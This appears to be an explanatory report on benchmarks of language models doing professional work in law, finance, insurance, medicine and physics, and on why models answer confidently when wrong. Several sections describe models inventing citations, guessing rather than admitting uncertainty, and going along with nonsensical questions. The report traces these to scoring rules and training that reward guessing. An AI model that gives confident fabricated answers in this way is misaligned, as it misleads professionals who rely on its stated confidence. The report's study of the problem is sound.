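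On the English tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 with web search scored an average of 63.0% and passed 43.5% of tasks. Hunyuan 2.0, the weakest model with search, averaged 30.2% and passed 3.0%. Claude's average score was about twice as high, but it passed more than 14 times as many tasks. Both comparisons are accurate, since the average score measures how much of the required content a model produced and the pass rate measures how often it produced enough to reach a fixed standard.

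Partial credit can also mislead, because easy points, such as those for structure and formatting, raise the total without making the advice any sounder. Across both languages, Claude Opus 4.6 with search earned 90% of the points for structure and formatting, but only 73% for reasoning and 67% for factual information.

The wording of results can add to the confusion. *XpertBench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a test from ByteDance, reports a peak "success rate" of 66%. This is the weighted share of checkpoints that answers from the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, satisfied, but it could be misread as the share of tasks the model completed. Most tasks have 15 to 40 checkpoints, and the share of tasks on which the model satisfied every one would be much lower.

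The hardest profession also differs between the two partial-credit tests. In XpertBench, GPT-5.4 scored 85% in finance and 65% in law. Yang and colleagues found finance consistently difficult, while the best models often did better in law and health care. If performance dropped sharply on expert-level finance work, both tests should show it. More likely, finance covers such different tasks that the average score depends mainly on which ones the experts happened to write.

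*GDP.pdf* has the strictest marking of the four tests. Surge AI's latest leaderboard, from November 2026, has GPT-6.1 Sol first with 35% and GPT-6 Astra second with 34.2%. Artificial Analysis found a similar top score in its own run, 33.4% for Gemini 4 Neon. The best score in July was 30.7%, so progress has been slow.

Earlier results from Surge AI show how much the scoring method matters. GPT-5.5 passed 25% of the tasks but met 77% of the criteria, and Mistral Large 3 passed 2% but met 51%. If every task had 11 criteria, like the medical example, and errors were independent, GPT-5.5 would have passed about 5%. So errors probably cluster more on this test than on Harvey's. That makes sense for questions that depend on one footnote or exclusion, because a model that misses it will fail several criteria at once.

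| Test | What the score counts | Best result | Date of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Tasks on which experts rated the model's work as good as or better than a professional's | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2025 |
| XpertBench | Weighted share of checkpoints | 66.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 2026 |
| OneMillion-Bench, English | Weighted share of criteria, with penalties | 63.0% (Claude Opus 4.6 with search) | March 2026 |
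| OneMillion-Bench, English | Tasks that score at least 70% | 43.5% (Claude Opus 4.6 with search) | March 2026 |
| GDP.pdf | Tasks that meet every criterion | 35% (GPT-6.1 Sol) | November 2026 |

Three of these tests use tasks chosen for their difficulty. Garre and colleagues kept a question only if at least two leading models made a serious mistake on it, and Yang and colleagues kept a task only if several agents failed it. The XpertBench team favoured tasks that challenged the best models. Garre and colleagues acknowledge that their pass rates describe performance on "adversarially selected professional tasks", not document work in general.

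GDPval's tasks are meant to represent the normal work of each occupation, and it is the only one of the four that compares models with people. In 2025, experts rated the best model's work as at least equal to a professional's on almost half the tasks. The experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. Artificial Analysis now runs a version of GDPval with current models, but it reports Elo ratings, which rank models against each other, so a firm can't tell from a high rating how often a model's work is as good as a professional's.

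### Tests that vary the difficulty

A single score can't show a sharp drop, because it covers only one pool of tasks. Researchers have to compare results on easier and harder questions scored the same way to look for one.

*AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models correct false statements about health, finance and law. Each prompt begins with "As we know", confidently states something false, and then asks a question. A model passes if its reply would make the reader realise the statement is false. The basic prompts concern widely known facts, such as how compound interest works, and the advanced ones need specialist knowledge. There are 100 of each in health and 50 of each in finance and law.

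The table gives the accuracy of six models from 2025. The middle column leaves out every question on which a model returned an empty or malformed reply.

| Field | Average, basic → advanced | Average without malformed replies | GPT-5, all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 79.5% → 64.7% | 90.0% → 78.5% | 90% → 87% |
| Finance | 91.7% → 71.7% | 98.2% → 78.3% | 96% → 82% |
| Law | 70.0% → 76.0% | 77.6% → 88.1% | 94% → 92% |

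The largest average drop, in finance, is 20 points. If the step from basic to advanced counts as one level on the logistic curve described earlier, that drop corresponds to a steepness of about 1.5, much closer to the slope (1) than to the cliff (5). The comparison is rough because the size of a level is arbitrary.

The drop also varies widely between models, which the average does not show. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, fell from 96% to 54% in finance, which does look like a sharp drop. GPT-5 fell by 14 points in finance and barely at all in the other two fields. The drop therefore depends at least as much on the model as on the subject, and a firm that uses a small model to save money may see a sharp drop that it would not see with a larger one.

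In law, the models did better on the advanced questions than on the basic ones. Szelestey and colleagues suggest that advanced questions contain more helpful context, or that models have picked up popular legal myths from their training data. One of the most successful basic prompts includes the claim that the police may demand identification from anyone at any time. Many people believe this and write it online, but few hold any view about the law on settlement negotiations, so a model has fewer myths to learn there. GPT-5 was an exception when all replies counted, but its two scores differ by only one question out of 50.

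The test measures something narrower than expertise, though. The prompt about identification goes on to ask who authorises a search warrant. A model that answers correctly without mentioning the false claim is still scored as failing. Ignoring the claim may be unhelpful, but it doesn't prove that the model believed it. Two levels of difficulty also can't show whether performance drops suddenly or gradually. That takes at least four or five levels, including some between the point where the model nearly always succeeds and the point where it nearly always fails.

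GDPval has a finer scale, because its tasks take from under two hours to several weeks. Models beat professionals most often on tasks of up to two hours, and their win rate fell steadily as tasks got longer. This is the best evidence across professions for a gradual decline. But long tasks aren't necessarily more specialised, and Garre and colleagues found that a document's length was only weakly related to how hard a question was. Several of their hardest items are one-line questions about a single table or figure.

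A smooth average can also hide sharp drops that come at different points for different kinds of task. GPT-6 Astra's repeated failures on particular tasks in APEX-Agents suggest that such drops exist. Overall, the evidence is against a single sharp drop at the edge of professional expertise, but a firm could still find one in its own work.

### What users reject

Researchers chose the tasks in all these tests, but on Arena, a website for comparing language models, users write their own prompts. Each user reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or marks both as bad.

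*What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026) analysed these votes for battles between the 25 strongest models. Before reasoning models appeared, users marked both answers bad in 17% to 20% of battles. The rate fell to about 12% after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and to about 9% in the latest period.

Gostev then picked out roughly 40,000 expert prompts, which are harder and more realistic requests from people's own fields. On expert software tasks, the share of battles with two bad answers fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. The share fell sharply on quantitative tasks such as mathematics and physics, but less in medicine, finance and law. Gostev suggests that developers may have put less effort into training models for these last three fields.

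Each vote describes a pair of answers, so these figures are not error rates for a single model, which could fail much more than 9% of the time. If the two models failed independently, each would have to fail 30% of the time for both to fail in 9% of battles (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). If they always failed on the same prompts, each would fail only 9% of the time. The true rate is probably in between, since some prompts are hard for every model.

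The votes also measure satisfaction, which can differ from accuracy. Someone may reject two correct answers because they are dull or too long. This method is least able to detect confident failures. For example, a user who asks about a contract may vote for an answer that overlooks an exclusion, because the answer reads well and the user doesn't know the exclusion exists.

The mix of prompts has also changed. People who found in 2024 that a model could explain a blood test may now upload a full medical history and ask for a treatment plan. If requests get harder as fast as models improve, the share of bad answers will stay the same. Harder requests could explain some of the slow progress in medicine, finance and law, and so could rising expectations. The votes can't separate these causes, because nobody ran the 2024 prompts on the 2026 models and asked the same users to judge the answers.

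## What makes a specialist request hard for a model?

In October 2026, researchers reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved 49 of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. The same model completed only 7% to 9% of Harvey's legal tasks, so how hard a task is for experts can't by itself explain why models fail. The physics problems came with nearly everything needed to solve them and had one right answer each. The professional tasks that models fail often leave out a fact that an expert would ask for, or require the model to find every relevant issue in a large set of documents. These two difficulties seem to matter most for the best current models. Poor memory for rare facts matters less than it used to, at least when the model can look things up.

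### What the physics problems had in common

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked experts for the hardest problems they could devise in their own fields for *TheoPhysEval*. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. One example builds on a published paper that works out a property of black holes in five dimensions. To work out the same property in four dimensions, the agent must find the paper, adapt the equations and solve them numerically.

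The agent doesn't have to decide what the question is. Chandra and colleagues point out that in real research, someone must first choose a good question and turn it into something that can be calculated. A partner who asks an associate for "a comprehensive report" leaves much of that work to the associate.

Astra failed only one problem, which asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. The solution involves some play on the terms in the prompt, and no other model solved it either. A single problem is weak evidence, but this one most resembles a vague request from a client.

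The contrast with professional work comes partly from how tasks were selected. Chandra and colleagues kept problems that agents could solve, while several professional benchmarks kept only tasks that models had failed. Still, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) supports the physics result, since it found models close to the maximum score on leading physics tests after experts regraded the answers. *PHYRD* (2026) examines derivations as well as final results, and the remaining failures include missing arguments, so even in physics a model can do worse when its whole argument is graded.

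### Facts that rarely appear in training text

A model stores what it learns in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A fact that appears thousands of times in the training text gets thousands of small adjustments, while one that appears twice gets very few, and training on other text can overwrite them. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys how training loses such rare facts.

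Kandpal and colleagues showed in 2023 that accuracy on rare facts rises with the logarithm of a model's size. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found the same pattern in newer models, using about 1,300 questions sorted into seven levels of obscurity. Among open models, ten times as many parameters added about 16 percentage points to accuracy. GPT-5.5 answered 83% of the questions overall and 67% at the second-hardest level. At the hardest level, where some questions ask for the research field of a little-cited computer scientist, the best models answered 22% to 28%.

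At a given size, newer models did not know significantly more than older ones, but they improved by about two points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science that relies heavily on reasoning. A small new model can therefore reason as well as a large old one but know fewer facts, and this may not show until someone asks about an obscure regulation.

The physics results are evidence against this explanation for the largest models. Astra solved 46 of the 50 problems without web access, even though many need formulas from specialist papers. Rare facts also can't explain most failures on Harvey's tasks, where the folder contains the client's documents. They better explain the citations a chatbot invents when it answers from memory. Li's questions are mostly about founding years, institutions and researchers, so the percentages don't apply directly to law or medicine.

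### Private rules that differ from common practice

A model learns from public text what insurers usually do, and that general knowledge can override the private guidelines it has just been given. For this reason, small models in the underwriting test by Dsouza and colleagues recommended products the insurer didn't sell. Models that did this more often tended to be less accurate overall.

Larger models mostly avoided the problem, but a capable model can still fail by not looking for the rule. Agents in the investment banking tests often failed this way.

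*Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* suggests instructing the assistant to use only the supplied documents and to cite a source for each risk factor, then having a second model challenge the draft. The citations make the work easier to check, but a model can cite the right clause and still misapply it.

### Facts missing from the request

Clients often leave out important facts, as members of the public did when they asked models about symptoms. Most test questions include everything needed to answer them, so they don't show whether a model would detect missing information.

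*Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (Richardson, Meyers and colleagues, 2026) uses 635 invented insurance applications, some of which lack information needed for a decision. In one example, the insurer accepts a grocery shop only if its grocery area is under 5,000 square feet, so an applicant who leases 12,000 square feet and uses half for groceries is over the limit. If the application doesn't give the grocery area, the system should look for it in outside property data and, if it can't find it there, pass the case to a person. A model that assumes a plausible area instead will produce a decision that looks sound but has no basis.

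Asking more questions doesn't help a model enough unless they are the right ones. In the test by Dsouza and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1.6 questions per task that the simulated underwriter couldn't answer, compared with 0.15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which was also more accurate. In law and finance, Scale AI found that handling uncertainty was a weak point for all five models it compared. All of these are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

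The perfect scores on Coverage Cat's test suggest that models do well on specialist requests when the rules are clear. A firm that can list the facts it needs can remove much of the difficulty. The hard cases are those where nobody thought to list a relevant fact, such as whether a bakery has tenants living above it.

### One answer or every issue

An early mistake in a physics calculation usually leads to a wrong number, and the agent can often catch it by calculating the number another way. A missed clause in a legal memo is harder to catch because nothing in the memo shows that it's missing. The agent has to decide when it has looked hard enough, and it can stop too soon.

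In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that can find one answer to a question can also find the others. They collected 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which sources disagree. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. Kimi K3, the best of 32 models, gave at least one reported answer and no wrong ones on about 98% of questions, but gave every reported answer on only 52%.

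If a model recalls the two accounts independently, these figures are consistent with it recalling the more common account about 95% of the time and the rarer one about 55% (0.95 × 0.55 ≈ 0.52). Pan and colleagues also found that models gave more complete answers when the rarer account appeared in more documents. A test that accepted either account alone would not have detected the incomplete answers.

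Their questions test memory, so they are only indirect evidence about reading files. The near misses on Harvey's tasks and the many omissions in the NOHARM medical study are more direct evidence. Some of these failures may come from poor search habits, which developers can probably correct through training.

### Rules that depend on place and date

The right answer to a question about notice periods can differ between Texas and Ontario, and both answers may change next year. Training text contains all the versions, often without clear labels, and a model is most likely to reproduce the one that appears most often.

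Some of the weaker models made a similar mistake in physics. On the black hole problem, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 found the published formulas, which hold only in five dimensions, and used them unchanged. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 adapted them correctly.

*InvestPhilBench* (Chen and Qu, 2026) gives an example from finance in which the right answer depends on the date. Warren Buffett mocked airline shares in 2001, later built a holding worth about $7.7 billion, and sold it in 2020. An answer that presents any one of these positions as his permanent view is misleading. An LLM judge found mixed-up dates or positions in 1% of answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3% from GPT-5.5, but 16% from the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

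There is little direct evidence from law on how jurisdiction affects model performance. PRBench's questions in law and finance cover 114 countries and territories and 47 US jurisdictions, but Scale AI doesn't report scores by place. The drop on multi-jurisdiction questions in Vals AI's 2025 research test is based on very few questions. The best models seem able to handle a difference between jurisdictions when the request spells it out, but it is less clear how often they notice one that the request doesn't mention.

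### Work that a program can't mark

Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, the attempts are scored, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics or code, a program can score thousands of attempts cheaply. For a legal memo, the developer has to pay lawyers or rely on an LLM judge, which makes mistakes. Models may therefore improve more slowly in fields that depend on judgement.

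The votes on Arena fit this explanation, since users' rejections fell less in medicine, finance and law than on quantitative tasks. But outsiders can't see how much training developers devote to each field, so the link to training is a guess. Progress in law has also been fast at times, with OpenAI's scores on Harvey's legal tasks roughly doubling between September and November 2026.

Useful training is clearly possible outside mathematics and code. In *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained Ant Group's insurance model. They used automatic checks to reward answers with a known solution, such as actuarial calculations, and a language model to reward open-ended ones. The insurance model scored only two points higher than a general model of the same size on actuarial reasoning,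 but eight points higher on customer dialogue and 20 points higher on compliance. The general model was already better at actuarial reasoning than at compliance, so it had less room to improve.

Softer rewards have their own problems. A model rewarded for staying faithful to a source can just copy it, so Zhu and colleagues had to penalise mechanical copying. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) proposes another approach, using a body of text to help reward the steps of a factual answer. If such methods work, the lag in judgement-based fields could be temporary.

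### Knowing a rule and applying it in order

Chen and Qu argue that models have a deeper problem, in that they can describe an expert's rules but struggle to apply them step by step. Their test uses the published methods of nine famous investors. The first step in Buffett's checklist, for instance, is to decide whether he understands the business. He has said that pharmaceuticals are outside his competence, so a drug company fails that step and the analysis should stop. A model that goes on to discuss the company's share price has not followed the checklist, however good the discussion is.

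In a pilot, older models such as GPT-4o scored 16 points lower on setting out a whole procedure than on explaining one principle. Four newer models scored two to four points higher on the procedure. Chen and Qu then marked each step separately for its name, its verdict and the reasons given. The three best models scored about 0.77 out of 1 on setting out a procedure and between 0.57 and 0.62 on applying one to a new situation.

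These lower scores are weak evidence of a gap between knowing and applying. The models had to recall each checklist from memory, so a low score could mean they had forgotten a step. They also lost marks for giving incomplete reasons, even when the verdict was right. Only 12 of the scored questions involved new situations, and nobody has checked the step scores against human marking. A cheap Gemini model did as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which suggests the measure may not detect differences in ability well.

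The evidence doesn't support Chen and Qu's broader claim that a similar gap of 15 to 30 points exists in finance, medicine and law, and that it reflects a structural limit of language models. The legal figure comes from GPT-4 in 2023. The 30-point figure comes from a 2021 finance test and compares human experts with a model, rather than what a model knows with what it can apply. Their own 16-point drop disappeared when they tested newer models, and the older gaps in other professions may have disappeared too.

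### How much do documents, tools and training help?

The measured effects of the usual remedies range from large gains to losses:

| Remedy | Model and test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | GPT-6 Astra, physics | 46 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Web search | GLM 5.3, physics | 26 of 50 | 21 of 50 |
| Simple retrieval of guidelines | GPT-5.2, underwriting | 77.6% | 76.9% |
| Agents that check for missing facts | GPT-5.2, underwriting | 77.6% | 86.5% |
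| Three retrieved principles | Two cheap models, investing | 0.65 and 0.69 | 0.81 and 0.84 |
| A whole framework or the exact source | The same two models | 0.65 and 0.69 | 0.73 and 0.72 |
| Insurance training | 32-billion-parameter models, insurance | 80.9 | 88.4 |

A model may use even the right document badly. In Chen and Qu's pilot, giving the model three short principles helped more than giving it the source behind the reference answer, which was often an investor's complete framework. On one question, the score fell from 0.82 to 0.49 when the model got the full source. Chen and Qu think the model followed the source's checklist too rigidly and didn't answer the question. The pilot had only ten questions, but its results are a reason to test whether supplying more text helps.

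Simple retrieval made no real difference in the underwriting test, where the basic system already had some guidebook text in its prompt. Richardson and colleagues got better results by dividing the work among three agents:

1. The first accepts clear cases, rejects clear violations and passes on the rest.
2. The second works out what is missing and looks for it in the guidebook or in outside data.
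3. The third does any calculation the rule requires, such as the grocery area, and returns the case for a decision.

With this arrangement, even the small GPT-4o mini scored 85.1%, well above the larger GPT-5.2 on its own. Some of the gain probably comes from extra information, because only the three-agent system could look up the outside data, which a fifth of the applications were designed to require. The system still got about one application in seven wrong. AI generated the guidebook and applications, though people checked the expected decisions.

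Web search can also introduce errors. In one physics problem, Claude Opus 5.5 used starting values from a relevant paper although the prompt gave different ones. It didn't make this mistake without web access. GLM scored lower with web access largely because a sign error spread through a set of linked problems, so search may not be the cause. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once and regard most of the differences as within the margin of error. On PRBench, Scale AI found that search helped some 2025 models and hurt others. When search failed, models often got lost trying to piece together irrelevant material.

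Domain training, which continues a model's training on material from one field, produced a more consistent gain in insurance. Ant Group built both the model and the benchmark in the last row of the table, but the model also beat its general counterpart by seven points on the insurance benchmark from Beijing's Central University of Finance and Economics. The model kept its general abilities and did no better than its counterpart on health questions. Zhu and colleagues say a rival model trained for finance lost general ability, but their main comparison doesn't show how it performed before that training. The rival scored only 39 on actuarial reasoning. Domain training also can't keep up with rules that change every month.

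Professional products combine several of these remedies. OpenAI's Astra for Law, which has a legal search index, completes about six percentage points more of Harvey's tasks than the general model. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), practising physicians compared answers blind and preferred OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool, to Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Most of the questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, which could favour it, but it also led on questions from HealthBench.

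People can prefer an answer that is incomplete. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists named misread studies, omitted concepts and missing references as the main weaknesses of summaries from tools that retrieve medical papers. Such tools can find good sources and still leave out an important one.

### Causes, warning signs and remedies

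| Cause | Warning sign | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Rare facts | A name, date or citation has no source | Retrieve the source, or use a larger model if there is none |
| Private rules | The advice follows industry custom and cites no internal rule | Supply the rules and require a citation for each decision |
| Missing facts | The answer to a brief request asks nothing and states no assumptions | List the required facts and refer cases that lack them |
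| Many issues in long files | The work doesn't mention some of the documents | Ask for findings from every document before the draft |
| Place and date | The answer doesn't say where or when the rule applies | State both in the request and retrieve the current text |
| Work that a program can't mark | The format is excellent but the reasons are thin | Use a model trained with expert feedback and have an expert review the reasoning |

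## Why does a model sound sure when it is wrong?

A language model learns professional style from millions of examples but may see a specialist fact only once or twice, so it can write a convincing sentence about a fact it hasn't learned. Most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which encourages developers to build models that guess. Models can learn to decline to answer instead of guessing, and some now do so far more often than older ones. But their stated confidence still tends to be too high on hard questions, where professionals most need it to be accurate.

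### Style is easier to learn than facts

Legal citations have much the same format everywhere, with two parties, a volume, a page and a year. That format is so common in the text used for pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word, that the model rarely gets it wrong. But a minor decision may appear in that text only once, so when a lawyer asks for an authority on a narrow point, the model can write a correctly formatted citation to a case that doesn't exist. The same imbalance between common forms and rare facts may explain why models got full marks for style on the five difficult clinical cases but less than half marks for reasoning.

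*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) opens with the example question "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT gave a term from statistics, Claude an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek a kind of group purchase. All three answers were wrong, and none included a request for context or an admission of ignorance.

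A model has a kind of internal uncertainty, because it gives every possible next word a probability. For a stranger's birthday, it may spread that probability over hundreds of dates. But it has to write one date, and "born on 7 March" reads the same whether that date had a probability of 99% or 1%. The uncertainty becomes visible only if someone asks again. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for one researcher's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

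### Why rare facts set a floor on errors

That example comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the *Nature* paper by the same team at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They argue that pretraining leads to errors even if every sentence in the training text is true:

1. Anyone can use a model to sort true statements from false ones, by checking whether it gives a statement a probability above some threshold.
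2. Writing true statements is harder than sorting them. When half the statements to be sorted are true and half false, the model's error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting. If it sorts 10% of them wrongly, about 20% or more of what it writes will be false.
3. Some facts follow no pattern. Nothing else about a person reveals their birthday, so if the date is missing from the training text, the model can't tell the true date from a false one.
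4. For facts of this kind, the model's error rate is at least about as high as the share of them that appear exactly once in training.

Although the model has seen the facts that appear only once in its training text, counting them helps to estimate how many facts it has never seen. This method goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the text states birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those statements are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then roughly 20% of the birthdays in new, similar text would probably belong to people whose birthdays weren't in the training text. A model that writes like its training text will supply dates for these people too, and nearly all will be wrong, because only one of 365 possible dates is right for each person.

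*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved a simpler version of this limit. The newer result also covers questions, as well as training text that includes "I don't know".

The proof assumes that the facts are arbitrary, with many possible wrong answers. The floor therefore fits a filing date or a docket number better than a question of legal reasoning, where a model can work out much of the answer from general principles. The proof also assumes that the model is calibrated in a weak sense, so that the probabilities it gives to text roughly match how often such text occurs. Pretraining pushes a model towards this kind of calibration.

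It also applies only to a model that has had no training beyond pretraining. Kalai and colleagues reject the popular claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. It would predict ordinary text poorly, but a professional tool doesn't have to do that well.

The theory doesn't explain very well why models often invent references, one of their most notorious errors. Authors publicise their work, so most books and articles are mentioned in many places, and few should count as one-off facts. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database is. The same could be true of court decisions, which later cases and commentaries cite repeatedly. If so, rarity alone can't explain invented citations.

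### Why guessing pays

In post-training, developers reward answers that people or automatic graders prefer. This removes many errors, including common misconceptions, but it can damage calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. An OpenAI chart that Kalai and colleagues reproduce shows that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. One plausible reason is that raters who can't check an answer about an obscure regulation can still reward it for being clear and direct.

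Scoring rules add a simpler incentive to guess. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of being right would average 0.05 points by guessing and zero by abstaining, so guessing is always the better strategy.

Now suppose a wrong answer costs one point. If the chance of being right is p, a guess is worth p − (1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 50%. With a penalty of t points, the guess is worth p − t × (1 − p), so it pays only when

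p > t / (1 + t)

The table applies this to a model that is 60% sure of the notice period in a contract:

| Points lost for a wrong answer (t) | Guessing pays above | Average score from answering at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Few tests penalize a wrong answer more than an admission of uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine mark every answer right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty, while the tenth gives a little credit. Strict professional tests can have the same effect, because a legal memo that calls a clause unclear may fail the same criterion as one that misreads it.

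The *Nature* paper shows how this can make a more careful model look worse. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini by answering nearly every question, but it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

A simple fix was tested on four leading models from late 2025. Each model answered a question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The published scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% of questions to 14%, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. Most firms would give up seven right answers per 100 questions to avoid 30 wrong ones, but the fix lowers GPT-5's score on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

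Telling the models the scoring rule helped, but not enough. They abstained more as the stated penalty rose, which suggests that they can adjust to the stakes. But at penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the fix, which is worse than they would have scored by never answering.

This experiment shows that ordinary scoring can discourage a useful fix. It doesn't show how much of models' overconfidence comes from leaderboards, and developers have other reasons to reduce errors, such as keeping customers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, even though most tests still reward guessing. They also point out that real users rarely say how serious an error would be. Searching for sources helps, but a model that finds nothing still scores better by guessing.

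### How often models guess

The benchmark AA-Omniscience measures whether a model abstains when it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields including law, health and business. Models get no search tools and are told to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. One question asks for the heat content of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is right, "25" is partly right, "28.0" is wrong, and "I'm not certain" counts as not answering.

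The benchmark reports two main figures besides accuracy:

- **Index** = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions. It runs from −100 to 100 and amounts to a penalty of one point for each wrong answer.
- **Hallucination rate** = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not answered). It is the share of wrong answers among all those that were not correct.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not among all the answers it gives. A model with 60% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate fails to answer 40 questions in 100 correctly, and gives wrong answers to 20 of those. If it abstains on the other 20, it gives 80 answers in total, and a quarter of them are wrong.

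OpenAI's models improved a great deal on this measure in 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), the firm behind the benchmark, found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. GPT-5.6 Sol had almost never declined to answer when it lacked the correct answer. For a model with 60% accuracy, the same fall would reduce wrong answers from 37 to 20 per 100 questions. The best index score also rose, from 4.8 in the original paper to 44 in September 2026.

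In October, Artificial Analysis released a version with 3,000 questions. It dropped those that had become too easy and corrected others, so new scores are not comparable with old ones. On the current board, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score, the new name for the index, of 67. The difference between the two means that about 12% of its answers are wrong. The table compares it with three hypothetical models:

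| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not answered | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% | 67 |
| A model with 60% accuracy | 60 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 40 |
| A tiny model that rarely answers | 2 | 1 | 97 | 1% | 1 |
| A model that never answers | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

The leading model thus has a higher hallucination rate than the 60% model, although it gives fewer wrong answers. It answers so many questions correctly that few remain, but it gives wrong answers to more than half of those.

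The bottom two rows explain how a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest hallucination rate on the old version in September, at 1%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. The model can't answer most of the questions, so it can only reach that rate by declining nearly all of the ones it can't answer. On the original 2025 leaderboard, a model that never answered would have ranked fourth out of 36.

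A low rate is more impressive in a capable model. Gemini 4 Argon, which leads one of the legal leaderboards, has a rate of 4%, so at most 4 in 100 of its answers are wrong. Its net score is below Fable 5.2's, which implies that it gets at most about two thirds of the questions right and leaves roughly a third or more unanswered or only partly answered.

Which model is better depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose Argon gets 60 questions in 100 right and fewer than two wrong. Fable 5.2 scores higher, 67 to about 58, if each wrong answer loses one point, but Argon scores higher, about 55 to 43, if each loses three. Argon becomes the better choice once a wrong answer does nearly twice as much harm as a right one does good, and in insurance or medicine the harm is often much greater than that.

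Leaderboards are also starting to penalize wrong guesses. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* bases 10% of the firm's overall model ranking on AA-Omniscience accuracy and 5% on avoiding hallucinations. Under those weights, a model with 60% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate benefits from guessing only if the guess is at least 77% likely to be right. Other tests in the same ranking still give no credit for answering "I don't know".

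### Questions that make no sense

A model can also sound sure because it accepts a nonsensical question. Gostev's BullshitBench, which Arena describes on its website, contains 100 such questions in the language of finance, law, medicine, physics and software. One example is how much of the variation in how often a team releases software comes from its indentation style and how much from the length of its variable names. A Claude Sonnet model replied that nobody can meaningfully measure this. A Gemini model objected at first, then justified both measures as signs of a team's engineering culture.

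Three LLM judges classify each reply as clearly rejecting the question, expressing some doubt, or treating it as valid. Across 88 combinations of model and settings, clear rejection rates ranged from 2% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, while GPT-5.4 rejected 48% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 37%. All of these models are older than GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

More reasoning often made the results worse. In several model families, the version that reasoned at length before answering rejected fewer questions than the version that didn't. Gostev read GPT-5.4's reasoning and found brief doubts about the premise, followed by many paragraphs of trying to solve the problem anyway. He suspects that developers reward models heavily for solving tasks and too little for recognising when a task has no solution. His hypothesis fits the guessing incentive, since a test made up entirely of solvable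 problems never rewards a refusal.

An independent critique, *BullshitBench v2*, argues that the test rewards an outright refusal to engage, so the scores partly reflect a model's style of reply as well as its ability to spot nonsense. A model that says a question is badly framed and then answers a sensible version of it might help a professional more, yet score lower. The three judges agree only about 80% of the time. One is Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself, but the other two come from OpenAI and Google, so favouritism seems unlikely to explain such a large lead.

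### Does stated confidence match accuracy?

Researchers measure calibration by asking a model how sure it is of each answer, and often summarise the results as the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. An error of 0.07 means that stated confidence differs from accuracy by about seven percentage points on average.

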